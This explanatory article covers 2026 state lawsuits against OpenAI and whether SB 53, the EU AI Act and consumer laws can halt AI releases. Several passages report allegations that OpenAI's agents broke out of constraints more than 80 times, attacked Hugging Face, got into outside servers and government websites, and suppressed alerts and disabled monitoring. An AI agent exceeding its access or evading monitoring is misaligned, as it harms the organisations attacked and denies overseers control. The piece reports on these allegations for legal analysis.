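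Opponents may still weaken these laws. In December 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports. If Congress passed one, it could override the state laws. xAI has also challenged a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, notes that future challenges to transparency laws could use the same arguments. If one succeeded against SB 53, companies might no longer have to publish a framework, and the duty to follow one would have little effect.

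### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the L.A. Times. The office sued on 16 November. It names two legal grounds in the complaint's caption, and SB 53 isn't one of them. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms or endangers the community, such as pollution.

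The opening paragraphs of the complaint explain the state's claim of deception in more detail than its claim that OpenAI broke internal policies, which they don't identify. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them, when it had evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. If California can prove this, it doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a particular line of a framework. It could still cite a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state use violations of other laws as the basis for a claim of an "unlawful" practice.

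Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. One agent that sent a question to an outside chatbot might count as one incident, and so might hundreds that spent two and a half days attacking a company. No one can tell whether 80 is high without also knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what its competitors would find if they counted the same way.

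The Associated Press reports that California's evidence includes OpenAI's own announcement in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had never looked for such failures would have given the state less evidence. A judge who finds against OpenAI could reduce this disadvantage by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

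California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If this is accurate, it shows why it is hard to prove that a company failed to keep its own gates. The useful evidence would be an internal file showing who allowed the tests to continue, what warnings they had seen and which policy they thought they were following. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish, but it doesn't require them to keep a sign-off file like this.

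California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. It says it will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. The case was less than a month old in early December, and the state's claims remain allegations.

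### Florida's request to stop development

Florida had sued much earlier, on 1 June. Its ten counts cover consumer protection violations, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The suit is mainly about harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, including by encouraging self-harm and violence. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, whereas California has not named any executive. If Florida succeeds, a chief executive who accepts the residual risk of a release may have to pay for some of the resulting harm himself.

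On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. He wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their constraints and got into other organisations' servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

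None of Florida's legal grounds depends on OpenAI having broken a framework. The state needs to persuade a judge that it is likely to win and that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money can't repair. But a suit about how OpenAI marketed a chatbot to families is an awkward basis for controlling which models the company may train in California, and the judge may decide that a narrower order about minors is enough.

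OpenAI has denied responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University that is part of the dispute. It says it wants to work with Florida and other states on policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The court does not seem to have ruled on the injunction by early December.

Other states have also turned to consumer law. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Consumer law is attractive because judges know it well and it applies to every product. Using it also avoids arguments about what "large-scale" or "sufficiently" means in a safety framework.

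### Can any of these laws stop a release?

None of these laws makes a developer wait for a government's permission. They differ in what officials can do before and after the launch.

| Law | Before a release | After a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish a report on the model no later than launch | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | A developer following the Code must determine that the risks are acceptable | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
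| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A judge can forbid an unlawful practice that a company proposes | Court orders and civil penalties |
| Florida's consumer protection law | A judge can grant a temporary injunction | Court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |

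The fines in SB 53 are small for companies of this size. The new version of Heron would earn $12 million a month, so it would cover a $1 million fine in two and a half days. The penalty would be far more serious if a court counted each day on sale as a separate violation instead of counting the whole release as one. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €2 billion could have to pay €60 million, enough to make a chief executive ask whether the risk report would persuade a regulator.

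The older, general laws give judges the clearest power to act before a model is released. But an attorney general has to know about the planned release, gather evidence and go to court in time, and companies often announce a model on the day they launch it. So this power is most useful against a company already in court. If Heron's developer were being sued over its previous agent, the state could ask the judge to block the next one's release until the company met certain conditions.

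A court order or settlement could also create a sign-off that a company can't change on its own. When Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its new privacy programme, and a false certification could have brought civil or criminal penalties. California could ask OpenAI for a similar arrangement, in which a named executive certifies before each major training run or release that the company has followed its own procedure. The risk of penalties would make that executive much less likely to sign a file without reading it.

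The court could resolve the California case without deciding how binding a framework is, because the state can win on deception or nuisance alone. To settle that question, an attorney general would have to bring a claim under SB 53 about a particular commitment and release. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been a good candidate, since both sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what the wording required.

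A judge in such a case would first have to decide whose interpretation of the company's framework to accept. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the company alone writes its framework. If the judge took the same approach, the company couldn't escape a commitment by later saying it meant something narrower. If she accepted any reasonable interpretation the company offered, only commitments that specify numbers, dates or named approvers would reliably bind it. She would also have to decide whether a stricter promise in a voluntary policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, counts when the company has published a separate document for regulators.
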